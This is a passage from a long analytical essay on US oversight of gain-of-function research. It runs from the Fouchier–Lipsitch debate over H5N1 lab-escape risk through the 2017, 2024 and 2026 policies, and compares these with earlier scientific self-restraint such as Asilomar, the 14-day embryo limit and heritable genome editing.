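A more basic problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards' effects together as though they would fail independently. If nobody notices an exposure, the worker gets neither antiviral drugs nor quarantine, so both fail at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that in all three of the CDC accidents then in the news, staff had moved dangerous material out of a level 3 laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. People in the receiving laboratory therefore had no reason to take special precautions. If even one infection in 100 bypassed the safeguards this way,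 they could reduce the total risk by at most a factor of 100, however many there were. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's other figures, that would still leave an expected 20 to 16,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

Klotz (2015) tested the infection rate separately in another letter to *mBio*. At the rate from the US records, 30 laboratories would have a 45% chance of at least one infection over ten years. At Fouchier's rate of one per million laboratory-years, the chance would be 0.03%. But if one infection in ten led to a pandemic that killed 140 million people, even a 0.03% chance of infection would mean an expected 4,200 deaths. Fouchier's infection rate therefore isn't low enough by itself to make the risk negligible. His argument also depends on his 20,000-fold reduction in the chance of spread, and the evidence for that reduction is weaker.

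Fouchier's other arguments were stronger. The average American laboratory is a poor guide to the risk in one with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff, and he knew of no infections in a decade of flu transmission studies. He also thought the true death rate from H5N1 could be far below 60%, since mild cases often go uncounted. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many uncounted mild cases, but they considered the question unsettled.

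He added that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since natural ones had occurred about every 30 years. This is probably true, but it helps his case only if the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. One pandemic every 30 years is a risk of about 3.3% a year. If a laboratory added 0.1% a year to that risk, the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, its research would have to reduce the expected harm from natural pandemics by about 3% to offset the added risk, assuming both kinds of pandemic are equally deadly. At the bottom of their range, a reduction of only 0.3% would be enough. If such research did help health agencies prevent pandemics, it could be worth a substantial risk.

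### Whether ferrets predict anything about people

The benefit was also in dispute. Fouchier and Kawaoka had justified the experiments as a way to learn which bird-flu viruses might start a human pandemic. But in arguing about the risk, Fouchier said that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people, which weakened that justification.

Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which a quarter of the viruses that scientists adapted to ferrets were dangerous to people. The estimated risk of the research would fall by three quarters, but health agencies that relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus at least three times out of four. Fouchier denied that the ferret model was useless. He thought it could teach scientists the basics of airborne transmission, as long as they validated the results before applying them to people. His view is reasonable, but that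 would be a more modest benefit than early warning of a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected to comparing the experiments with doing nothing, because the same money could pay for other flu research, surveillance or vaccines. The chance of unexpected discoveries wasn't a reason to prefer the risky experiments either, since safer work can also produce them. Defenders answered that only an experiment could prove that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals. The proof was new, but some countries had already begun preparing for an H5N1 pandemic, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the proof affected preparations.

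In their reply to Fouchier, they quoted him as calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They also quoted NSABB member Michael Imperiale, who told *Science* in 2012 that the paper had led the board to believe that infection through the air was lethal to the ferrets. None of the ferrets infected that way had died. The board's first advice therefore rested partly on a misunderstanding of the experiment, which its members had read about in a manuscript by the researchers whose work they were reviewing.

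Neither side was neutral. Fouchier disclosed that NIH and the European Union funded his transmission research. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly backed the moratorium and had argued that people with no clear personal stake should direct the official assessment.

### The official assessment

NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do that assessment. Casagrande (2016) told NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the eight-month study covered accidents, misuse and benefits, and compared research on altered viruses with research on natural ones.

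The comparison did not address the main dispute, which was how likely an escape was. Gryphon lacked so much basic data on laboratory accidents that it reported relative risk instead of absolute risk. It could estimate how much more dangerous one virus was than another if both were handled in similar laboratories, but not whether an escape would happen once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, later called for research to fill these gaps.

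Other writers have nevertheless drawn an absolute figure from the report. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes it to suggest a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a global pandemic, with deliberate misuse posing about as much risk again. Given Gryphon's own caution, this range is only a rough guide. It also covers the whole country, while the earlier estimates were for one laboratory. Klotz's figures imply that NIH funded about 15 laboratories in this field. The estimates for all 15 would then be:

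| Estimate | Yearly chance of an accidental pandemic |
|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, multiplied by 15 | 0.15% to 1.5% |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, based on Gryphon | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier, multiplied by 15 | At most about 1 in 2 billion |

The figure based on Gryphon's report is 15 to 75 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but around a million times higher than Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Inglesby may therefore have overstated the risk, but the figure doesn't support the claim that it was negligible.

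These estimates also show why nobody could judge the pause by whether a pandemic followed. The pause held up at most 18 projects for a little over three years, or about 57 project-years. If each project posed the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby assigned to a laboratory, there was a roughly 0.6% to 6% chance that the pause prevented a pandemic. On Fouchier's figures, the chance was close to zero. Either way, the work most likely would not have caused a pandemic if it had continued.

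NIH's role was awkward because it had paid for the H5N1 experiments and was now managing the study of how dangerous such experiments were. NSABB advised on the study's design (NSABB 2016), but NIH oversaw the contractor. Using an outside firm and a published framework left less room for bias.

### Four projects in seven years

In May 2016 NSABB recommended defining the riskiest research by its expected result instead of by a list of viruses. Work would get special review if it was likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The White House adopted most of this in January 2017 as guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. HHS issued its own version that December, which ended the pause for the research it funded. Other departments did not issue their own versions, so the pause formally continued for the research they funded.

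From then until 2024, HHS reviewed four proposals under P3CO. Two were the frozen projects that it approved with changes in 2018. The third was submitted in 2019, and HHS funded only the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens. It rejected the fourth in 2024. These outcomes suggest that the reviewers were willing to change or refuse projects, but they reviewed fewer than one a year.

Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. He contrasts it with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same place, and some may have understood the category too broadly. If these factors don't explain the gap, most of the relevant work was escaping review. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) report in *The American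 Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* that a workshop of scientists with varied views found that such research makes up a very small fraction of biology, which gives some support to the view that the survey overstated the amount.

It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the most important decision came before the review, when the agency funding a project judged whether it met the definition. The best-known example is a grant for bat coronavirus research, part of which took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO applied, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. Critics still argued that HHS should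 have reviewed the grant. Epstein thinks the definition was subjective enough to allow NIH's decision, which is a good reason to have someone other than the funder decide.

Outsiders could not check these decisions because the reviews were secret. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS did not say how many projects, if any, researchers had withdrawn after referral. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish reviews before work began and to require a senior official to sign off on approvals. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed risk assessment could be an information hazard, but that does not justify hiding how many proposals an agency considered and decided not to refer.

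### The 2024 policy

The pandemic renewed scrutiny of the rules. In January 2023, GAO criticised HHS for not explaining what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen, which left funding agencies to interpret the phrase. That March, NSABB recommended extending the rules to moderately transmissible and moderately virulent pathogens, since COVID-19 had done enormous damage despite a fairly low death rate. It also recommended ending the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, combining P3CO with the dual-use rules, and making reviews more transparent.

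The White House accepted much of this in May 2024. Its new policy, since replaced, combined the two sets of rules, dropped the exemptions, and defined "reasonably anticipated" as an outcome that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". Agency heads could waive review in a declared emergency for 180 days at a time.

The 2024 policy also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which by 2017 had become a requirement that the new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein finds the omission hard to explain. Reviewers still had to find that a project's potential benefits justified its potential risks, but he worries that researchers could always say basic knowledge might one day be valuable enough.

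In the Lipsitch-Fouchier dispute, estimates of the risk from one laboratory differed by a factor of 40 million, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the benefit. A reviewer who has to compare the two can approve or reject almost any project in good faith by choosing different inputs. Under the 2024 policy, those reviewers still worked for the agency paying for the research or for its parent department. Reviewers don't need to know how often laboratory workers get infected or how well quarantine works to judge whether a pathogen could plausibly cause a pandemic without the experiment. That judgment also takes expertise, and they may get it wrong.

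## What does US policy forbid in biology today?

The policy that replaced the 2024 rules in July 2026 bars federal funding for a category of experiments called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. This restriction is meant to spare reviewers some of the work of comparing uncertain risks with uncertain benefits. But someone still has to decide which experiments belong in the category, and the definition makes that difficult.

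### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

The change began with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which President Donald Trump signed on 5 May 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it affects universities mainly through the funding those agencies provide. This one required them to stop funding gain-of-function research in countries that don't comply with US oversight policies, according to Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight*. It also put White House officials in charge of writing stricter rules. In the meantime, agencies had to suspend potentially dangerous projects they were already funding.

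Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* sent grantees the order's list of worrying outcomes. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. NIH would also suspend all other work that met the definition, at least until the new policy arrived, and every grantee had to review ongoing research.

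NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. The 2014 pause had held up at most 18. About half of the 40 involved tuberculosis, which surprised many scientists because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some of the others studied human antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

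The objection about tuberculosis is good but incomplete. Resistance to treatment is one of the outcomes on the list, and a cure with antibiotics is less reassuring if the experiment produces bacteria that survive them. It is unclear how many of the suspended projects did this. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, so a sudden epidemic would still be unlikely. The suspension of the antibody projects is harder to explain, because they involved no pathogen that could leak. The remaining worry would be that their results might help someone design a virus that evades immunity, which is an information hazard rather than a containment problem.

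Scientists had complained from the start that the order's wording was vague. Several experts told *Science* in May 2025 that it could cover low-risk studies with large potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, who had helped lead the case for the 2014 pause, cautiously supported the order. That July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter raising concerns about how the government was carrying out the order. The many signatories included the Association of American Medical Colleges and the American Society for Virology.

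A prompt policy might have settled some of this. But the administration missed the order's deadlines, as Reason (2025) reported that September, and the policy came more than 14 months after the order.

### Seven outcomes

The policy runs to 12 pages. The United States Government dated it 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. Research counts as DGOF if it meets two conditions. It "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it could also do serious harm to society. In general terms, the outcomes are:

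1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting a useful immune response, or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

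As Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* points out, most of these categories appeared in the Fink Report, a 2004 study of how people might misuse biotechnology. Wain-Hobson is the HIV researcher who objected to how flu scientists ended their own pause in 2013. The earlier dual-use policy required a review of its seven kinds of experiment but did not ban them.

The new policy has no list of pathogens. It defines a "biological agent" as any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a person, an animal, a plant or another living organism, or can spoil food, water or equipment. Read literally, this includes a virus that infects only bacteria. A doctor who made such a virus kill more kinds of bacteria, hoping to treat infections with it, would achieve the fifth outcome. The project would stay out of the forbidden category only because it wouldn't meet the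 second condition, serious harm to society.

There was a good reason to drop the list. In *The Bioweapons Problem*, alexwasburne, a supporter of the order who says he advised the NIH director's office, argues that biology is too fuzzy for a list of named strains to capture. He writes that scientists in Wuhan studied bat coronaviruses because these might cause a pandemic, yet the US list didn't include the viruses because they were too distant from the original SARS virus. The horsepox synthesis had already exposed the same weakness in the list.

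Under a footnote, the first outcome "includes creation of mirror organisms", which are hypothetical engineered microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Some scientists fear that they could threaten every living thing. No government had passed a law against making them, according to 虎嗅网, and some scientists thought a ban premature. Wain-Hobson called the footnote excellent.

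The footnote is also very short. The policy doesn't define a mirror organism or mention research on individual mirror molecules, which is far from building a living cell. Agencies could treat some intermediate steps as potential DGOF research, but they would have to decide which ones. The footnote also doesn't fit well under "enhancing" an agent, since there would be no natural mirror microbe to enhance.

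### Four categories

The policy sorts the research it covers into four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF research | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could do significant harm to society | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Could potentially result in one of the same seven outcomes, and could do the same harm | Allowed after an independent body reviews it to make sure it isn't DGOF research |
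| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Any life sciences research in a listed country, or by a listed institution or person outside the United States | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Work that could threaten health, safety, the economy or national security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to supervise |

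The third category covers all life sciences research in listed countries, whether or not it is dangerous, so NIH could not fund a study of rice yields or childhood asthma there. Four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, must draw up the list. Huxiu (虎嗅网) expects the list to include China.

### Forbidden or only reviewable?

The definitions of DGOF and potential DGOF research share the same seven outcomes and the same forecast of harm. DGOF research, which is forbidden, has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the outcomes, while potential DGOF research, which is reviewable, "could potentially result" in one.

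The policy explains only the lower end of this scale. Research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy never defines "substantial risk". If experts put the chance of an outcome at 0.1% for one project, 5% for another and 40% for a third, the first probably needs no special review and the third is probably forbidden, but the second could be treated either way.

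The answer also depends on whether the reviewer assesses each test or the whole project. Suppose a project tests 100 altered viruses, and each has an independent 1% chance of showing one of the seven outcomes. Any single test looks fairly safe, but the chance that at least one virus shows such an outcome is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, which most people would call substantial. The policy refers to "research" throughout and doesn't specify which it means.

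Intention also matters, because research that "seeks" an outcome counts as DGOF however unlikely it is to succeed, as long as it could also harm society. Two scientists could therefore run nearly the same experiment but have their work classified differently because they were trying to learn different things.

Forecasting harm is harder still. The policy defines "significant negative societal consequences" as substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, with examples ranging from overwhelmed hospitals to lost trade in a farm commodity. An information hazard can count. Research meets the test if it "could" have such consequences, with no minimum probability, and the policy doesn't specify whether reviewers should assume that the laboratory's containment works. A reviewer who assumes an escape will forbid much more than one who assumes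 containment works. Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the likelihood of an escape by a factor of millions.

The policy also considers benefits, although its opening says that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance". A footnote to the definition says that when research contributes to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, that benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. The footnote has no clear purpose unless this weighing can take a project out of the forbidden category, in which case the ban is partly a risk-benefit review.

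Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could carry out the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Judging by the policy's text alone, that seems right. An agency that read "substantial risk" narrowly and gave countermeasures a lot of weight would forbid very little, while one that read the phrase broadly and gave countermeasures little weight could stop a good deal of ordinary microbiology.

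### One proposal from start to finish

A virologist at an American university might want an NIH grant to study how a common respiratory virus escapes antibodies. Her results could help vaccine designers aim at parts of the virus that can't easily change. They would also come close to the second outcome, and to the third if doctors use any of the antibodies as drugs.

Before she applies, she has to decide which category her work belongs in and attest to that in writing. If she plans to use only harmless fragments of the virus, she could argue that she isn't working with a biological agent, because the definition covers a microbe's components only if they can cause harm. If she plans to grow live virus in the presence of antibodies, she would be unwise to claim that escape is highly unlikely, and she might worry that she is "seeking" it. Her best argument is probably that a variant able to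 escape one antibody would still be exposed to all the others in a typical person's blood, so it couldn't do much harm to society. She declares the project potential DGOF research.

She must then complete a first analysis of risks and benefits with her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest, before she submits the proposal. The policy encourages universities to include local residents on the committee but doesn't require it. A designated official also certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful.

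NIH checks her attestation and may put the project in a different category. If it wants to fund the work, it asks her and the committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to prevent DGOF research. It also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and its materials, and notice to journals before she submits a paper.

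The policy's definition of this plan says that it is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research", although the policy elsewhere permits potential DGOF research after review. The most sensible reading is that the plan should remove the risk and not merely contain it. But a strict reviewer could take it to mean that a project can go ahead only after the researcher has changed it enough that it no longer counts as even potential DGOF research.

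NIH sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. Intelligence and defence agencies can contribute information. The panel should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the material, "to the extent practicable". In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security, agency heads can request an expedited review within 30 days.

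The policy leaves the panel to write its own criteria. It doesn't revive the "No Blue Sky" principle, under which a new pathogen had to be a credible source of a natural pandemic, but the panel could adopt something similar. In the virologist's favour, viruses do evolve naturally to escape antibodies.

If the panel recommends the project and NIH funds it, the researcher must follow the approved plan, and the university's committee must check at least once a year that she does. NIH must approve any change to the plan. If the risk rises, she should stop and tell the committee, the designated official and NIH, who decide whether the project needs another review. If the work may have become DGOF research, she must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours.

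Suppose that in the second year one variant escapes far more antibodies than anyone expected. If she sees the significance at once, she loses the experiment and perhaps the grant. She may face worse consequences for missing it, because the policy penalises a failure "to recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research. An honest scientist who misjudged an ambiguous result could therefore face the same penalties as one who hid it, unless the agencies' guidance distinguishes between them.

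Those penalties include immediate loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life sciences money. An agency may treat a scientist's violation as the university's own, so in principle every biologist on campus could lose their grants because of one laboratory. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that universities also risk lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining federal money by false statements, because compliance counts as material to the government's decision to pay.

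If the virologist had instead attested that her work was neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, most of this process would never have started. NIH might have caught the mistake. Otherwise, the main check is a random audit, in which the review body may examine up to 25% of such attestations each year, with no required minimum. Even at that limit, about three in four wrong attestations would go unaudited. A single panel is unlikely to get near the limit, because every applicant for federal life sciences money has to make an attestation.

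Facing a five-year penalty for a mistake, a careful scientist has reason to declare any doubtful work or choose a different project, while a careless one can sign the form and will probably never hear about it again. If many careful scientists declare doubtful work, the panel could be very busy. Under the previous rules, the health department reviewed four proposals in about seven years, while NIH suspended ten times as many projects in 2025 alone.

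### What the policy leaves out

Because this is a funding rule, a company that takes no federal money can still do DGOF research.

The funding ban doesn't apply to non-federal money, even at a university that also receives federal grants. The university must still check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main federal funder each year. The policy also "strongly" encourages it to have procedures for stopping DGOF research. A Senate bill of February 2025, which GAO describes, would have gone further by denying federal research grants to any institution that conducts certain gain-of-function research.

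Purely computational work, including the use of software to design a new form of biological agent, is also exempt unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. This boundary is sensible if the danger is a laboratory leak, but the policy also counts information hazards as a form of harm, and a good design for a dangerous virus could be one. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and artificial intelligence, which suggests that officials know about this gap but haven't decided how to address it.

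The policy also says that it doesn't prohibit developing "essential medical products" or countermeasures against bioterrorism, but it provides no procedure for claiming an exemption on those grounds. A vaccine developer whose experiment might achieve one of the seven outcomes must follow the same steps as the virologist.

### Reasons for and against

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as fulfilling a promise he had made to the public at his confirmation hearing. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives and national security, and he emphasised enforcement and transparency. He wrote that work on biological agents can carry inherent risk even with strong safeguards, but he didn't estimate how much risk the forbidden experiments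 pose or how much the ban would remove.

The US government says in a summary that the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". One document has indeed replaced four, but the standard is hard to call clear when the policy never defines the phrase that separates forbidden research from the rest.

Bhattacharya also wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work, 虎嗅网 reports. The new panel improves on the earlier system because it serves the whole government and its members' names are public. But the funding agencies set it up and help decide which proposals reach it, and the policy doesn't say they must follow its recommendations. *Reason* pointed out in 2025 that oversight fully independent of the funding department would take an act of Congress.

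ASM (2026) called the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written" and warned that broad definitions and high penalties would hold back work on infectious disease and leave the country less ready for outbreaks. ASM has an interest here because it represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, but the policy's text supports its complaint about ambiguity. Its prediction about preparedness is less certain. The best evidence for it so far is the suspended tuberculosis and antibody projects, and nobody has shown what they would have found.

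Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do such research safely. He did welcome the policy as a step towards making other countries meet American standards. Better laboratories would reduce accidents but wouldn't stop anyone from misusing a published result.

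Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, telling Reardon she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on" infectious disease research of all kinds. Nothing in the text shows that intention, but the policy could have that effect anyway. Her more useful point is that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The 24-hour rule is meant to deal with this by letting work start and stopping it if the result is alarming. That would be reasonable if the rule didn't also threaten scientists who fail to recognise what they have found.

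Wain-Hobson considers the same vagueness a strength. He thinks lists could never cover everything that will come up in biology, so he welcomes a category of doubtful cases that people have to consider one at a time. He also approves of a ban that would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the resurrection of the 1918 flu virus, and he notes that the policy makes the lead scientist responsible.

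He and ASM are partly talking about different experiments. Nearly any reading of the policy would forbid the bird-flu work, because its aim was to make the virus more transmissible. For clear cases like that, the ban is simpler than the old review and harder to get around by argument. ASM is worried about the much larger amount of research in which a worrying outcome is possible but not intended. Vague wording helps with that research only if the reviewers are good and quick, and if scientists trust them enough to disclose their doubts.

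### What had happened by December 2026

Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the agencies' guidance to universities and the list of entities of concern. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities, and each department has until the same day to issue guidance specific to its own mission. 虎嗅网 gives 26 October for the review body, apparently counting from the policy's release on 28 July.

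Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no announcement of the review body, the guidance or the list. This is weak evidence that the agencies were late, since they could have acted with little publicity. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy's release but no later step. In September, the specialists David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were still collecting comments on their own white paper about what the guidance should contain, according to Pandora Report (2026).

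A delay would matter most for the suspended projects, because the policy keeps the 2025 suspension in force until departments have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist, however long that takes. 虎嗅网 reported that all 40 projects remained on hold and that NIH had since paused at least several more. New work can be delayed too, because a university must have its policies and procedures in place before it can send a funding agency any proposal it classes as potential DGOF research. The virologist with the antibody study may therefore not yet be able to apply.

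## Can scientists forbid research to themselves?

The July 2026 policy bars federal money for mirror organisms. Scientists who had once hoped to build them asked for such a bar in December 2024. Researchers often see a danger before officials do, because they know which experiments are coming next. But their careers may depend on those experiments, and they can't punish a colleague who goes ahead anyway. The flu researchers who paused their own work in 2012 also decided when to resume it.

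| Case | Who called the halt | What it covered | What enforced it | What ended or broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 11 American scientists, 1974 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Peer pressure, then NIH funding conditions | A conference ended the halt after seven months, and NIH later relaxed its rules |
| Human embryos | A British government committee, 1984 | Growing embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days | Criminal law in Britain, law or guidelines elsewhere | It has held, but scientists now want to extend it |
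| Heritable genome editing | Scientists' statements and a summit, 2015 | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Disapproval and uneven national rules | He Jiankui announced edited babies in 2018 |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists, 2024 | Building mirror organisms or complete sets of their parts | Funders' refusals, including the US funding bar | No known breach |

The embryo limit differs from the other cases because scientists didn't impose it on themselves. It is still a useful comparison because researchers also followed it where no law required them to.

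### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread among people.

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile research.

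The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two of the technique's inventors, who were giving up their own work. Nobody could enforce the request. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. That is hard to verify because nobody was inspecting laboratories. But the halt was easy to keep because it was narrow and the letter proposed a way to end it, through an NIH committee to write guidelines and an international meeting early the next year.

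About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Containment was to match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as evidence came in. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which the participants expected to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". Some experiments stayed off limits for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

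NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them in 1978, as tests and experience did not reveal the feared hazards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Some biologists concluded that the alarm had been a mistake. I think that judges the decision by what people learned later. A short delay was a small sacrifice when nobody knew how the new organisms would behave, and the rules included a way to loosen them.

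The better criticism is that the meeting neglected deliberate misuse and public values. The summary statement discusses accidents and containment at length but has no passage on misuse, though the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time and would later use genetic engineering in it. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that technical questions dominated and that the participants began writing guidelines only after lawyers raised the subject of liability. The scientists were deciding how to do the work safely, and mostly left the question of whether the public wanted it done to others, such as the lay board that later reviewed it in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

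Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy tried to do better at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025. They brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the agenda included biological weapons and artificial intelligence, as the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* records, and the guests included artists and civil society groups. Participants drafted "entreaties", and 27 received enough signatures to be published. The organisers required at least 30 for each, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

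The wider guest list didn't satisfy everyone. Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended on a grant, subtitled her account "Move fast, don't ask questions" (*The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, Kosmehl 2025). The 27 entreaties are also not binding. In 1975, NIH was ready to turn the scientists' advice into funding conditions, but no single agency could do that for entreaties on such different subjects.

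### The 14-day limit on embryos

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for the new technology. In 1984 the committee proposed allowing scientists to study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to go further. Parliament put this limit into law in 1990. Canada, Australia and Sweden adopted the same limit. The United States has no such federal law, but its scientists generally followed professional guidelines that set the same limit.

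The committee chose 14 days because a structure called the primitive streak appears around then. The streak marks the start of the body plan, and after it forms an embryo can no longer split into twins. This was a reason to stop around two weeks, but it didn't settle the moral question. People who believed that an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation thought the limit far too late, and others saw no moral change on day 15. Warnock defended a fixed number partly because everyone can count. An inspector can check the dates in a laboratory notebook without having to decide when an embryo becomes a person.

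The limit held for decades, but for most of that time nobody could break it, because scientists could rarely keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Then in 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. This is good evidence that the rule restrained scientists, but it also meant that the rule was now preventing research they might otherwise have done.

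Pressure to change the 14-day limit soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work and suggested that countries discuss it with the public. In November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit, which would need a change in the law. Supporters say that many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, which scientists have almost no other way to observe. There is some force to the objection that a limit does little if it is moved as soon as it blocks research, but the committee's compromise weighed the embryo's status against the value of the research, and the research is now worth more than it was in 1984.

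Scientists can also study these weeks with embryo models, which they grow from stem cells instead of fertilised eggs. If the models are accurate, they weaken the case for extending the 14-day limit. But the more accurate they get, the harder it is to justify exempting them from that limit.

### Heritable genome editing

Edits to the genes in a patient's blood cells are not inherited, but a child born from an edited embryo may pass the changes on. By 2015 the CRISPR editing technique had made editing embryos cheap enough for many laboratories to try. Early that year several groups of scientists, including one with Berg and his fellow Asilomar organiser David Baltimore, urged colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. In December an international summit chaired by Baltimore said it would be irresponsible to proceed until safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal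 consensus".

The summit allowed laboratory research on embryos but clearly ruled out starting a pregnancy unless certain conditions were met. Those conditions were much less clear, and the summit gave no one the job of deciding whether a project had met them.

In November 2018, just before a second summit, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical case was very weak, because clinics already had a safe way to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child. The edits also didn't match the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none made the plans public.

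Chinese rules already forbade making gene-edited babies, as He Jiankui did, but they carried little punishment. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China added a specific offence to its criminal code. The punishment may have deterred others, since nobody else had credibly announced a gene-edited baby by the end of 2025.

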